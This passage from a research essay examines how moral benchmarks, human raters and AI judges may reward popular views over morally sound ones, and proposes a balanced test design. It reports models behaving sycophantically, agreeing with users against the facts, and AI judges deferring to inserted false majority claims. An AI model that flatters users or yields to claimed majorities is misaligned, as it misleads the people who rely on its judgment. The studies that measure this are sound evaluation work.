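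$$\Delta = \left| P_{\text{human}} - P_{\text{model}} \right|,$$

where each $P$ is the share of answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers call it acceptable, the gap is 0.30.

The ten models included GPT-4o mini, o1, o3-mini, three Claude models from the 3 and 3.5 series, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT group and 0.28 for the Claude group. A "council" that pooled answers from the different models had the smallest gap, 0.22. The models' answers were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap grew as agreement fell. On the most divided dilemmas, it reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

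Part of this pattern follows from how the gap works. A system that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% agree. Because the dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, the system's average gap would be roughly 0.25, the same as for the GPT models. Yet it would score 100% on a test with majority labels, which would hide the fact that it never expresses the minority's view, even when nearly half the people asked hold it. The GPT models don't behave exactly like this, since their gap on the most divided dilemmas was smaller than 0.45.

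Models also justified their verdicts with a narrower range of values than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values. The ten that models cited most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's own top ten. The researchers then gave models samples of the values that people tend to cite on each topic, which cut the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas.

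A smaller gap means that a model matches the spread of opinion on the forum more closely, so the gap still measures popularity. If 80% of users accept something that is wrong, a model with a gap of zero accepts it 80% of the time. It at least expresses the dissenting view the other 20% of the time, which training on the majority label does not teach a system to do.

### The same verdict for different reasons

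Two systems might both reject advice against interracial marriage, one because the advice wrongs the couple and the other because most people now reject it. They would get the same score, though only the first would have given that answer in the 1950s. Asking for reasons as well as verdicts might help tell them apart.

For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Octavian Machidon and colleagues collected new verdicts and reasons for 500 cases from ETHICS. In three of the five parts, annotators and models chose their reasons from a fixed list. The researchers used the majority label only for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched it in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Four smaller open models, from the Gemma and GaMS families, matched it in 79% to 86%.

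Agreement on reasons was much lower. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons that both parties chose by the number that either chose. For commonsense cases, the overlap between an annotator and a model averaged 0.35. But the overlap between two annotators was only 0.42, so most of the mismatch between people and models also exists among people. The three leading models overlapped with one another far more, at 0.69.

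The consistent differences are stronger evidence than the low overlap. In the duty cases, annotators decided whether an excuse was reasonable. For example, someone who should pay at a toll booth answers "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong. Across the duty cases, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models' answers seem to reflect the theft more than the question. However, Machidon and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

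In another case, the majority label penalises a defensible answer. A salesman claims that he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but none of the three leading models did. The models lose a point, although one could well argue that the customer owed the salesman nothing more after paying for the truck. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and may simply share a view of what customers owe.

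### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning in an answer and sets no correct verdict. Each of its 1,000 dilemmas has a rubric of at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, such as identifying who is affected or explaining a trade-off. Each criterion has a weight of 1 to 3, or −1 to −3 if a good answer should avoid what it describes. The score is the share of the total weight, ignoring signs, that an answer earns. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and −3, an answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third earns 6 of 8 points, or 75%.

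The rubrics came from 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had doctorates. One expert wrote each rubric, a second reviewed it, and the research team checked the result. To see whether the rubrics favoured one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. The difference is not significant, but a test with a sample of this size could miss a bias of several points.

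A rubric of this kind lets a well-argued minority conclusion score as highly as a majority one, which a majority label can't do. But it also gives full marks to a well-argued defence of a wrong that most people accept, so it doesn't fill the missing cells. It still depends on agreement, though between two experts and a research team instead of several crowd workers. More than half of the experts live in the United States, and, as with any vote among philosophers, shared training may explain some of their agreement. Some criteria also penalise illegal advice, so an answer that recommends breaking an unjust law could lose points.

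Chiu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. On average, the models' written reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such low scores partly reflect the rubrics. The instructions for *MoReBench* required that each criterion describe something most good answers would include and not be tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the dataset against this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposed changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

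Many of the changes seem justified, since some criteria had combined several demands. But making criteria more general will almost always raise scores, and the two AI systems that decided which criteria were too specific were also among those being scored. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the test barely distinguished between them.

Requiring only what most good answers would include may also filter out unpopular moral reasons, much as dropping disputed cases filters out unpopular verdicts. Suppose a philosopher writes a rubric for a dilemma about a dinner party and requires answers to consider the animals being eaten. Few answers would mention the animals, so a checker might change the criterion to "considers everyone affected", and an answer that discussed only the guests could then pass. The new rubric would be fairer to ordinary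 good answers, but it would no longer reward an answer for raising the unpopular moral point.

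## What people and models reward when they rate moral answers

Majority labels and rubrics define a good answer before anyone reads it, but people who score moral answers directly apply their own standards. A high score from them can therefore reflect sound moral judgment, clear writing, a view the rater already holds, or a view the rater thinks most people hold. The studies of such ratings were mostly designed to answer other questions, and they do not rule out at least two of these explanations.

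### Moral explanations by GPT-4 and by students

For *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of short passages to 286 American adults, sampled to represent the population. Each passage explained why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the ten acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other, but participants did not yet know that AI was involved. They answered ten questions about each pair by choosing A, B or "no preference", including which writer was more virtuous and which passage they agreed with more.

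The researchers scored each question from −10 (someone chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs) to +10 (someone chose the student in all ten).

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 |
| More rational | −2.40 |
| Agree with more | −2.10 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 |
| More fair | −1.12 |
| More compassionate | 0.01 |

GPT-4 came out ahead of the students on every question in the table except compassion. On virtue, it won only about one more pair in ten than the students did, and its lead on intelligence was more than twice as large. Participants may have been responding partly to how polished the writing was, and GPT-4's passages were also about 25% longer.

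The study did not vary popularity. Almost everyone condemns armed robbery, so for acts like that the passages differed mainly in how well they explained a popular verdict. Two assistants chose the best passages from the work of 68 students, partly by how much they agreed with each one, which probably narrowed the range of views further. Aharoni and colleagues then averaged the answers to all ten questions, including the one about agreement, into a single measure of quality. The answers tended to correlate, but a passage could score well largely because participants shared its view.

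After the ratings, the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of participants were right more than half the time. They did not rate the passages again, so the results show how people rate AI's moral explanations when they think the author is human. Only seven participants had guessed otherwise. The study does not show whether the same people would have called GPT-4 more virtuous had they known it was an AI.

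### Agreement with GPT-3.5

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked about both the source and the answer. They took 60 scenarios from earlier psychology research. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were dilemmas about harming one person to save several, either at a distance (diverting a runaway boxcar) or in person (pushing someone off a bridge). For each scenario, 30 people and 30 runs of a GPT-3.5 model gave a yes-or-no verdict and a reason. The researchers collected answers from two versions of GPT-3.5 and made a third set by shortening one version's answers and adding typos to make them read more like a person's.

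A new group of 230 people then read about 45 answers each. For each answer, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the reason. They preferred human answers when nothing moral was at stake and AI answers in dilemmas about harming someone in person. They had no significant preference in dilemmas where the harm was at a distance.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may value the AI's more deliberate reasoning when the stakes are high. Another possibility is that the AI gave the popular verdict more often. Both versions of GPT-3.5 endorsed harming someone in person much less often than harming them at a distance, and most people also object to pushing a man off a bridge.

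The content of an answer predicted whether raters agreed with it, but its length and typos did not. Raters were more likely to disagree with reasons containing words typical of utilitarian arguments, such as "save", "lives" and "deaths", and more likely to agree with reasons that mentioned murder. But these words also vary with the type of dilemma. The utilitarian ones appear most in the scenarios where people are least willing to accept the proposed act, so raters may have been reacting to the act more than to the argument.

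Raters also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. This could be prejudice against AI, or some raters may have concluded that an AI wrote an answer because they disliked it, since they judged both authorship and agreement for the same answer.

This study cannot separate popularity from moral quality because it has no measure of moral quality. Raters reported only whether they agreed with an answer, so 70% agreement means that 70% of a small group of raters accepted its view.

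GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and current systems may differ from them in both style and verdicts. More recently, Myers and Everett (2026) studied what people expect of AI in general. In pilot studies for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, they told some British participants that experts expect AI to become highly intelligent and told others that experts doubt it. The first group expected AI to be more moral (3.20 versus 2.57 on a seven-point scale). The gap was slightly larger (3.65 versus 2.72) when the descriptions were of a fictional system that either succeeded or failed at designing a vaccine. People might likewise rate an answer as more moral because it seems clever.

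The wording of the question complicates this because it defines morality partly by agreement. Participants rated how far AI would support the "ethical values and behaviours that humans agree are important". Someone could give a smarter system a higher rating because they thought it would be better at working out what most people value, without expecting it to be right where most people are wrong.

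### Whether human feedback rewards agreement

AI developers call a system sycophantic when it sides with the user against the facts or good judgment. A common explanation is that raters reward answers that agree with them, and training then makes such answers more likely.

The most recent evidence suggests that this is true only in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preferences. Chatbot Arena contains votes by the public on competing chatbots, HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader classified users' claims and how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable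 one.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared when the user was right, and rewarding agreement with a correct claim is not a mistake. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for moral claims that the grader judged invalid. The collections differ in their raters, instructions and topics, so it is hard to say what caused this difference.

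The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time, which is reassuring for most of the table. But people often disagree about whether a moral claim is "invalid". If the grader tended to apply that label to moral claims few people accept, the last row would partly reflect popularity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not measure how many people accepted each claim.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the reward models that developers train on such preferences. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one, and generated 64 replies that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

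They also worked out when raters' choices produce such a tilt. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one. For a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly, what matters is the average log odds over all such pairs:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $B$ is positive, the reward model favours agreement on average, and lightly training the system to maximise its reward makes the system more sycophantic. This average can favour one kind of answer even when raters choose the other more often. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, where the agreeing answer endorses something outrageous. Then $B = 0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$, so the reward model slightly favours correction, though raters chose the agreeing answer 54% of the time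 overall.

The researchers then had a system write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. All of these questions had factual answers. To run the same test on moral questions, a tester would first need a defensible way to decide which reply is the correction.

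### Agreeing with the user, the rater or the majority

A user writes that a cashier gave them too much change and that they see nothing wrong with keeping it. A reassuring answer agrees with the user but may disagree with the rater and the majority, who think the money should be returned. Sycophancy concerns agreement with the user, so a sycophantic system changes its answer if the next user says the money should go back. A system that repeats majority opinion gives both users the same answer.

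By this measure, some systems follow the user more than the majority. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which models took either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they heard, whereas a system that always gave the majority's verdict would take the same side each time.

Raters who prefer answers that match their own view can teach a system different things, depending on whose messages they rate. In the earlier example of 100 such raters, 80 hold view A and 20 hold view B. If they rate replies to their own messages, A wins with the first group and B with the second, so the system learns to agree with whoever is asking. If they all rate replies to a neutral question written by someone else, A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the system learns majority opinion.

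Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, which they have not tested. Raters might favour replies that support a user's mistaken belief because agreeing is kinder, or because they share the mistake. If shared mistakes are a major reason, reward models trained on people's ratings of replies to their own messages should be more sycophantic than those trained on ratings of replies to others' messages. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, so their strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but it also fits several other explanations.

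A study could tell the three kinds of agreement apart by adding a term to the earlier equation for ratings:

$$\text{rating} = a + b \cdot \text{own view} + u \cdot \text{user's view} + c \cdot \text{popularity} + \text{error}.$$

The researchers would ask raters for their own view some time beforehand. They would then show everyone the same answer, but randomly vary whether the user's message agreed or disagreed with the answer's view, and whether raters read that 20% or 80% of people share that view. Suppose the average score rises from 3.0 to 3.6 when the user shares the answer's view, but stays the same when reported support rises from 20% to 80%. Raters would then be siding with the user and ignoring the majority. Every version needs to give a figure, because raters might otherwise take one user's opinion as a hint about what people in general think.

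Even then, a positive $u$ might only reflect instructions to reward helpfulness.

### Models that rate grammar, prices and morals

Developers also use AI systems as raters, so it matters whether these systems can distinguish different kinds of "good". For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer medicine. They made four versions of each, from error-free to badly ungrammatical, so that moral quality and grammar varied independently.

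One group of people rated the acts described in a set of sentences from morally wrong (−10) to virtuous (+10), and another group rated the sentences' grammar on a similar scale. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. "I donated my kidney" scored about 9 for morality with or without grammatical mistakes. The correlation was much higher in several models, for example 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B.

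The models' moral ratings closely matched people's and were unaffected by grammar, but the models rated a sentence's grammar lower when it described an immoral act. Qwen2.5 7B gave a correct sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about paying for clean water out of one's retirement savings 9.29. Large commercial models did not show this effect. Morality affected price estimates in more models. When each sentence mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, GPT-5.4 nano and several other models tended to value the object more highly if the act was good.

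Cho and colleagues also altered the internal activity of some of the models. They measured how a model's activity differed between sentences about good and bad acts, then reversed that difference while the model estimated prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between estimated and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This suggests that moral information had been interfering with the estimates.

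None of this measures popularity, though one check comes close. The researchers tested whether the models were simply giving unusual text lower moral ratings. A sentence's improbability under Qwen2.5 7B had little relation to its moral rating (a correlation of −0.15), which is slight evidence against that explanation. But improbability doesn't measure how unpopular a view is, because a popular view can be expressed in unusual words and an unpopular one in very ordinary words, such as "eating meat is wrong".

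The 17 acts also provide little evidence about unpopular opinions. Few people give a kidney to a stranger, yet people and models both rated it very highly, so a rare act can get a high moral score. But the view that donating is good is itself popular. Success at ignoring grammar also does not imply success at ignoring popularity, because many people would think that wide agreement bears on morality, while spelling obviously does not. To test this, researchers could extend the method by comparing a model's internal activity on popular and unpopular views of similar moral quality, reversing the difference, and checking whether its moral ratings change.

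### The same act and a different user

A model's moral ratings can also depend on the user's apparent identity. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) ran 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each conversation, the user mentioned one of 20 jobs, such as judge, teacher or debt collector, and discussed ordinary work problems without expressing any moral view. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong a single act was, from 0 to 100.

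GPT-4.1 mini's average rating of depriving someone of pleasure varied by up to 36.8 points depending on the user's job, and its average rating of breaking the law by up to 36.2. Gemini's widest gap was 21.7 points, for breaking the law. Ratings of killing varied much less in Gemini, where they averaged 99.5. For some users, including the judge and the debt collector, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing, which is hard to defend by any moral standard.

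Shifts this large are a concern for anyone who uses such a model to score answers, since it might score the same advice differently for a teacher and a lobbyist. The cause is less clear. The model may be inferring the user's beliefs and matching them. It may be reproducing opinions it associates with the user's profession, in which case a view's popularity within a group would be affecting the ratings. Or it may interpret the question differently depending on who asks. A casino pit boss who asks about cheating may mean cheating at cards, and a judge who breaks the law arguably does something worse than a teacher who does.

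Fourie and colleagues could not compare these ratings with ratings for a user whose job was not mentioned, because in early trials the models assumed a profession anyway. We therefore know that the ratings differ between jobs, but not which jobs change the rating a model would otherwise give. To test whether popularity affects the ratings, researchers could keep the job the same and add a statement about how many of the user's colleagues consider the act wrong.

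Larger models may be less sensitive to such cues. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user, unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else made little difference.

The instructions given to an AI rater also affect what it rewards. In another experiment, the same team had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 attractive-sounding values, then used the rubrics to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The team did not mention sycophancy in its request, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training on rubrics that promoted these values led to unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that promoted their opposites.

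The researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and a random set of values produced changes in both directions. Still, a rubric that rewards avoiding contention could plausibly penalise unpopular moral views too. The experiment doesn't show whether that happens, because it measured only agreement with the user.

### What has not been tested

No published study appears to have asked people or models to rate AI answers whose popularity and moral quality vary independently, so there is no direct estimate of how many points an answer loses for being unpopular when its moral quality stays the same.

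Any estimate has to assume that raters judge a view in an AI's answer roughly as participants in psychology experiments judged other people's acts and opinions. The head-count experiments with the pet dog and the lifeboat are the closest match because they concern approval. But their participants scored people's acts one at a time, whereas raters judge AI answers and often choose between two.

That last difference could make a small bias more important. Suppose raters think two answers are equally good on average, and the difference between a rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100. If popularity adds 3 points, within the range Deutchman and colleagues found for common acts, about 56% of raters will choose the popular answer. If it adds 13 points, as in the head-count experiments, about 74% will. The formula for reward models converts those shares to score gaps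 of about 0.24 and 1.06. The larger figure is probably too high for most AI answers because it comes from stories that leave people torn.

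## How to build a test set in which popularity and moral quality vary independently

Suppose a company wants to know whether its raters can tell a right answer from a popular one. It collects 200 answers that take a moral stand, measures how many people agree with each, and labels each right or wrong by a written standard. The numbers here are invented, but they reflect a reasonable guess that popular views are right more often than unpopular ones.

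| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 80 | 20 |
| Unpopular | 20 | 80 |

Popularity and the moral label match in 160 of the 200 answers, a correlation of 0.6. A rater who approves every popular answer and rejects every unpopular one therefore agrees with the moral label 80% of the time, which the company might find satisfactory. If the company instead takes 20 answers from each of the four cells, the most that the two rare cells allow, the same rater agrees with the label on only 40 of 80 answers, the rate expected by chance. A rater who applies the written standard correctly scores 100% on both sets.

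### Reading the four averages

Now suppose that raters score the 80 balanced answers from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 6.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Unpopular | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Popular minus unpopular | 1.4 | 1.4 | |

Being right adds 2.6 points and being popular adds 1.4. If the company had compared only popular-right answers with unpopular-wrong ones, it would have found a gap of 4.0 and could not have divided it between the two causes. If it had used the original pool, where right answers average 5.72 and wrong ones 2.28, it would have overestimated the effect of being right at 3.44 points, because most of the right answers there are also popular.

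The interaction is the difference between what popularity adds to right answers and what it adds to wrong ones. Here it is zero, since popularity adds 1.4 points to both. Another group of raters might give 6.0 to all right answers, 4.8 to popular-wrong ones and 2.0 to unpopular-wrong ones. The average effects would again be 2.6 and 1.4, but the interaction would be −2.8. These raters score wrong answers higher when they are popular, but don't mark right answers down for being unpopular. The first group does both, so a system trained on its ratings has more reason to avoid sound but unpopular advice. The scale can also produce an interaction, because popularity has little room to raise right answers if the popular-right ones already score close to 7.

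The company can estimate all of this with one regression, which extends the earlier equations for ratings:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = a + mM_i + cP_i + dM_iP_i + bV_{ij} + r_j + q_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the answer and $j$ is the rater. $M_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ if the answer is right and $-\tfrac12$ if it is wrong, and $P_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ if it is popular and $-\tfrac12$ if it is unpopular. With this coding and without the $V$ term, $a$ is the average of the four cells (4.0), $m$ is the moral effect (2.6), $c$ is the popularity effect (1.4) and $d$ is the interaction (0). $V_{ij}$ records whether the rater already held the view, and $b$ is how much holding it adds to the score. The term $r_j$ allows for generous and harsh raters, and $q_i$ allows for anything peculiar to one answer, such as a striking phrase. Without $q_i$, 100 raters scoring 80 answers would count as 8,000 separate pieces of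 evidence about popularity, when there are only 80 answers. Everything else goes into $e_{ij}$.

The $V$ term matters because raters belong to the public and share many of its views. Suppose that agreeing with an answer adds 2 points, and that raters agree with 75% of the popular answers and 25% of the unpopular ones, whether the answers are right or wrong. Shared views then account for 1.0 of the 1.4 points. At most, the remaining 0.4 could come from raters being swayed by popularity, and some of that may have other causes.

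The regression would also work on the full pool of 200 answers, since every cell contains some. Because popularity and moral quality overlap in that pool, the 200 answers give only about as much information as 128 balanced ones. That is still more than the balanced set's 80, so a company that can afford the extra ratings has no statistical reason to discard answers. But the balanced set gives more information per rating, and its simple percentage scores are safer to interpret.

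### Choosing real views or stating a share

A tester can fill the cells with real views that already differ in popularity. Large collections make this easier. For instance, Russo and colleagues sorted their dilemmas from the Reddit forum by how much users agreed, and a tester could draw from each level. Raters then respond to popularity as they normally would, through their own sense of what people think, and the tester doesn't have to tell them anything false.

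Using real views has a drawback, because they differ in many ways besides popularity. Accepting an unpopular truth often requires sacrifices, while popular wrongs tend to be comfortable for the people who accept them. If raters mark down an unpopular truth because of the sacrifice, the lower rating will show up in the regression as an effect of popularity.

The alternative is to keep the answer the same and change only the stated share of people who agree with it, as in the earlier experiments with 20% and 80%. Each rater sees one version, chosen at random. Length, tone and subject are identical in both versions, so they can't explain a difference in scores.

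Researchers already use this method to test AI systems as judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gave the system two answers, followed by the statement that "90% of people believe that Assistant A/B is better". *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted false claims that most people favoured the incorrect answer. On one dataset of human preferences, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76% to 65% and Llama 3.3's from 75% to 19%. On three others, GPT-4o lost 4 to 7 percentage points and Llama 3.3 lost 28 to 32.

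Both models are now old, and these datasets measure which answer people prefer, so the results don't show how far a false majority would change a moral rating. The claimed majority also always supported the wrong answer, so accuracy could have fallen because the extra sentence was distracting. That might explain GPT-4o's small losses. But distraction alone should not push accuracy far below the 50% expected from guessing, so Llama's 19% looks like deference to the stated majority. A better test would attribute each answer to the majority half the time.

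### What else a stated share changes

Telling raters how popular an act is can also change what they believe about the case. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) discusses surveys that describe a country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" and then ask whether to attack it. The label also affects where people think the country is, so a difference in their answers may have little to do with democracy. Similarly, raters who read that 80% of people would keep extra change from a cashier may conclude that the shop absorbs the loss. They would then rate the act higher because it seems less harmful.

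Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which check whether the figure changed beliefs that it shouldn't affect. In the cashier example, the tester could ask raters who pays for the missing money. If those who read "80%" more often say the shop does, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of popularity. The most useful placebo questions are about something that raters might infer from the figure and that would affect their rating, but that popularity doesn't actually change.

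Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent the problem. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work. Spelling out background details helped with beliefs about those details and closely related ones, so a tester should at least say that the money comes out of the cashier's wages. Writing the story so that chance determines the feature of interest tended to reduce differences in all background beliefs, though it raised other difficulties.

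For popularity, such a story might say that a local radio station tossed a coin to decide which of two speakers to broadcast, and that 80% of listeners now agree with the speaker they heard. Raters would then learn nothing from the 80% figure about who pays for the missing money, and very little about who is right. If the figure still raised their ratings, reasonable inference from other people's judgment would be a poor explanation for the increase. But the result might not apply to ordinary majorities, because few arise this way and some raters would think the listeners gullible.

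Raters may also disbelieve the figure. Suppose that those who read "80%" later estimate that 65% of people agree, and those who read "20%" estimate 35%. The 60-point gap in the text has produced only a 30-point gap in belief. If the two groups' ratings differ by 0.3, the effect of each percentage point that raters believed is

$$\frac{0.3}{65 - 35} = 0.01,$$

or 0.6 for the full 60 points. This correction assumes that the effect is proportional and that the figure affects ratings only through beliefs about popularity, which is why the placebo tests matter here too. It can't rescue a figure that nobody believes. Few raters would accept that 80% of people approve of refusing to hire women, so the method is best for questions on which they have little idea what the public thinks.

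Made-up figures also deceive raters, who may distrust later instructions if they find out. A tester could instead use true figures from two countries, but raters might then respond to the country rather than the figure. A tester could also report how real groups of ten people split. If opinion is evenly divided, about 5% of randomly chosen groups will have at least eight members who agree with a given view, so a tester with enough groups could truthfully report one that split eight to two and another that split two to eight. That would still mislead raters unless they knew how the tester had chosen the groups. Asking raters to suppose that 80% agree avoids deception, but people may not know how they would react to a real majority.

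Raters may notice the percentages, guess their purpose and adjust their ratings to help the researchers. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson replicated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling a random subset what the researchers intended did not alter the treatment effects. Paid raters may behave differently, since they depend on the company for work and might see percentages on hundreds of answers. It would be safer to show each rater only a few percentages, mixed with other information such as the date of the question.

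A tester could fill the four cells (popular or unpopular, morally better or worse) with real views, then randomly assign each answer a statement that 20% of people hold the view, a statement that 80% do, or no figure. Suppose the popular views score 1.4 points higher than the unpopular ones, but raising the stated figure from 20% to 80% adds only 0.2, even when raters believe it. Most of the 1.4 points then probably comes from raters holding the popular views themselves, or from other differences between the views.

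### Measuring popularity and applying the standard

To measure popularity, the tester first has to choose a specific population whose opinion counts, such as American adults in 2026. The tester then sets cut-offs, for instance calling a view popular if at least 70% agree with it and unpopular if at most 30% do. Only after that does the tester ask a sample from the population whether they agree with each view.

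Asking annotators to guess how many people agree with a judgment is cheaper than surveying the public, but it measures the annotators' beliefs about public opinion. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday rules of conduct, asks "What portion of people probably agree" with a rule and offers five answers, from under 1% to over 90%. The categories make the task less tiring, but there is no option between about 25% and 50%, so an annotator who thinks 40% of people agree has to round. Such guesses are useful for studying raters' beliefs, but they should not replace a survey.

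Guesses by AI systems are even less suitable because they can change with the format of the prompt, which shouldn't affect an estimate of a view's popularity. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) gave language models a similar question and compared their answers with people's. On rules drawn from a forum for confessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's distance from the human answers was 1.73 with one prompt format and 0.61 with another. Newer models may be less sensitive to format.

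The tester should first choose a moral standard, by argument from accepted premises, hindsight, expert judgment or informed reflection, and write it down. Other people, who haven't seen the survey results, should then label each answer using a question based on the standard, such as "Does this answer recommend profiting from someone's honest mistake at their expense?" They can do this reliably even if they think the standard is too strict. If the tester instead asked them whether the answer is morally wrong, their majority vote would make the label depend on popularity again.

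The tester also needs to collect each rater's own view, ideally some weeks before the ratings, because people who have just stated a view may rate answers to match it. After the ratings, raters should estimate how many people agree with each view. If they guess 60% for the popular views and 50% for the unpopular ones, they saw little difference in popularity, and a small effect in the regression would be weak evidence about whether popularity sways them. The estimates are less useful as a replacement for the survey figures in the regression, because someone who likes an answer may assume that others like it too, and then liking would cause perceived popularity.

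### Matching the cells

Views in different cells should be alike in length, tone, familiarity and severity. If the unpopular answers are longer or harsher in tone, raters may mark them down for that. Familiarity is harder to match because people hear popular views more often, but some minority views are well known. For example, most people have heard the argument for vegetarianism, even where few accept it.

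Severity needs particular care because unpopular wrongs, such as defending torture, are often worse than popular ones, such as keeping extra change. If raters take one extra point off the unpopular wrongs for being more severe, the estimated popularity effect, averaged over right and wrong answers, will be half a point too large.

Severity has to come from the written standard, for instance from how many people an act harms and how badly. If test designers instead ask people how wrong each view is and choose views with equal scores, and popularity already influences those scores, the matching removes the effect that the test is meant to measure.

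The Moral Foundations Vignettes show how much of this matching is practical. They are 132 one-sentence stories for psychology experiments, each describing a breach of one kind of moral rule, such as fairness or loyalty, or of a social convention. Every story begins "You see", is 14 to 17 words long and meets limits on reading difficulty. The creators tested the stories in three rounds, rewriting or discarding the failures after each round. About 30 people rated each story for wrongness, clarity, vividness, emotional impact and how often they came across such behaviour. If they thought the behaviour was wrong, they also said why. The creators kept a story only if at least 60% gave the intended reason and fewer than 20% gave any other single reason.

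The conventional stories, such as one about drinking coffee with a spoon, help separate strangeness from wrongness because they describe acts that are unusual but harmless. They averaged 0.2 for wrongness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.0 to 2.8 for the moral groups. Their low score doesn't prove that strangeness has no influence on moral ratings, because a conventional story stayed in the set only if most people called it not morally wrong. The moral groups also differed in severity, with disloyalty rated mildest and breaches of purity worst.

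The vignettes could not serve as a four-cell test, though, because they include no praiseworthy acts, and people rated how often they came across each act but not how many others would approve of it. A tester could reuse the format and the checks but would need new items.

### What rejected items reveal

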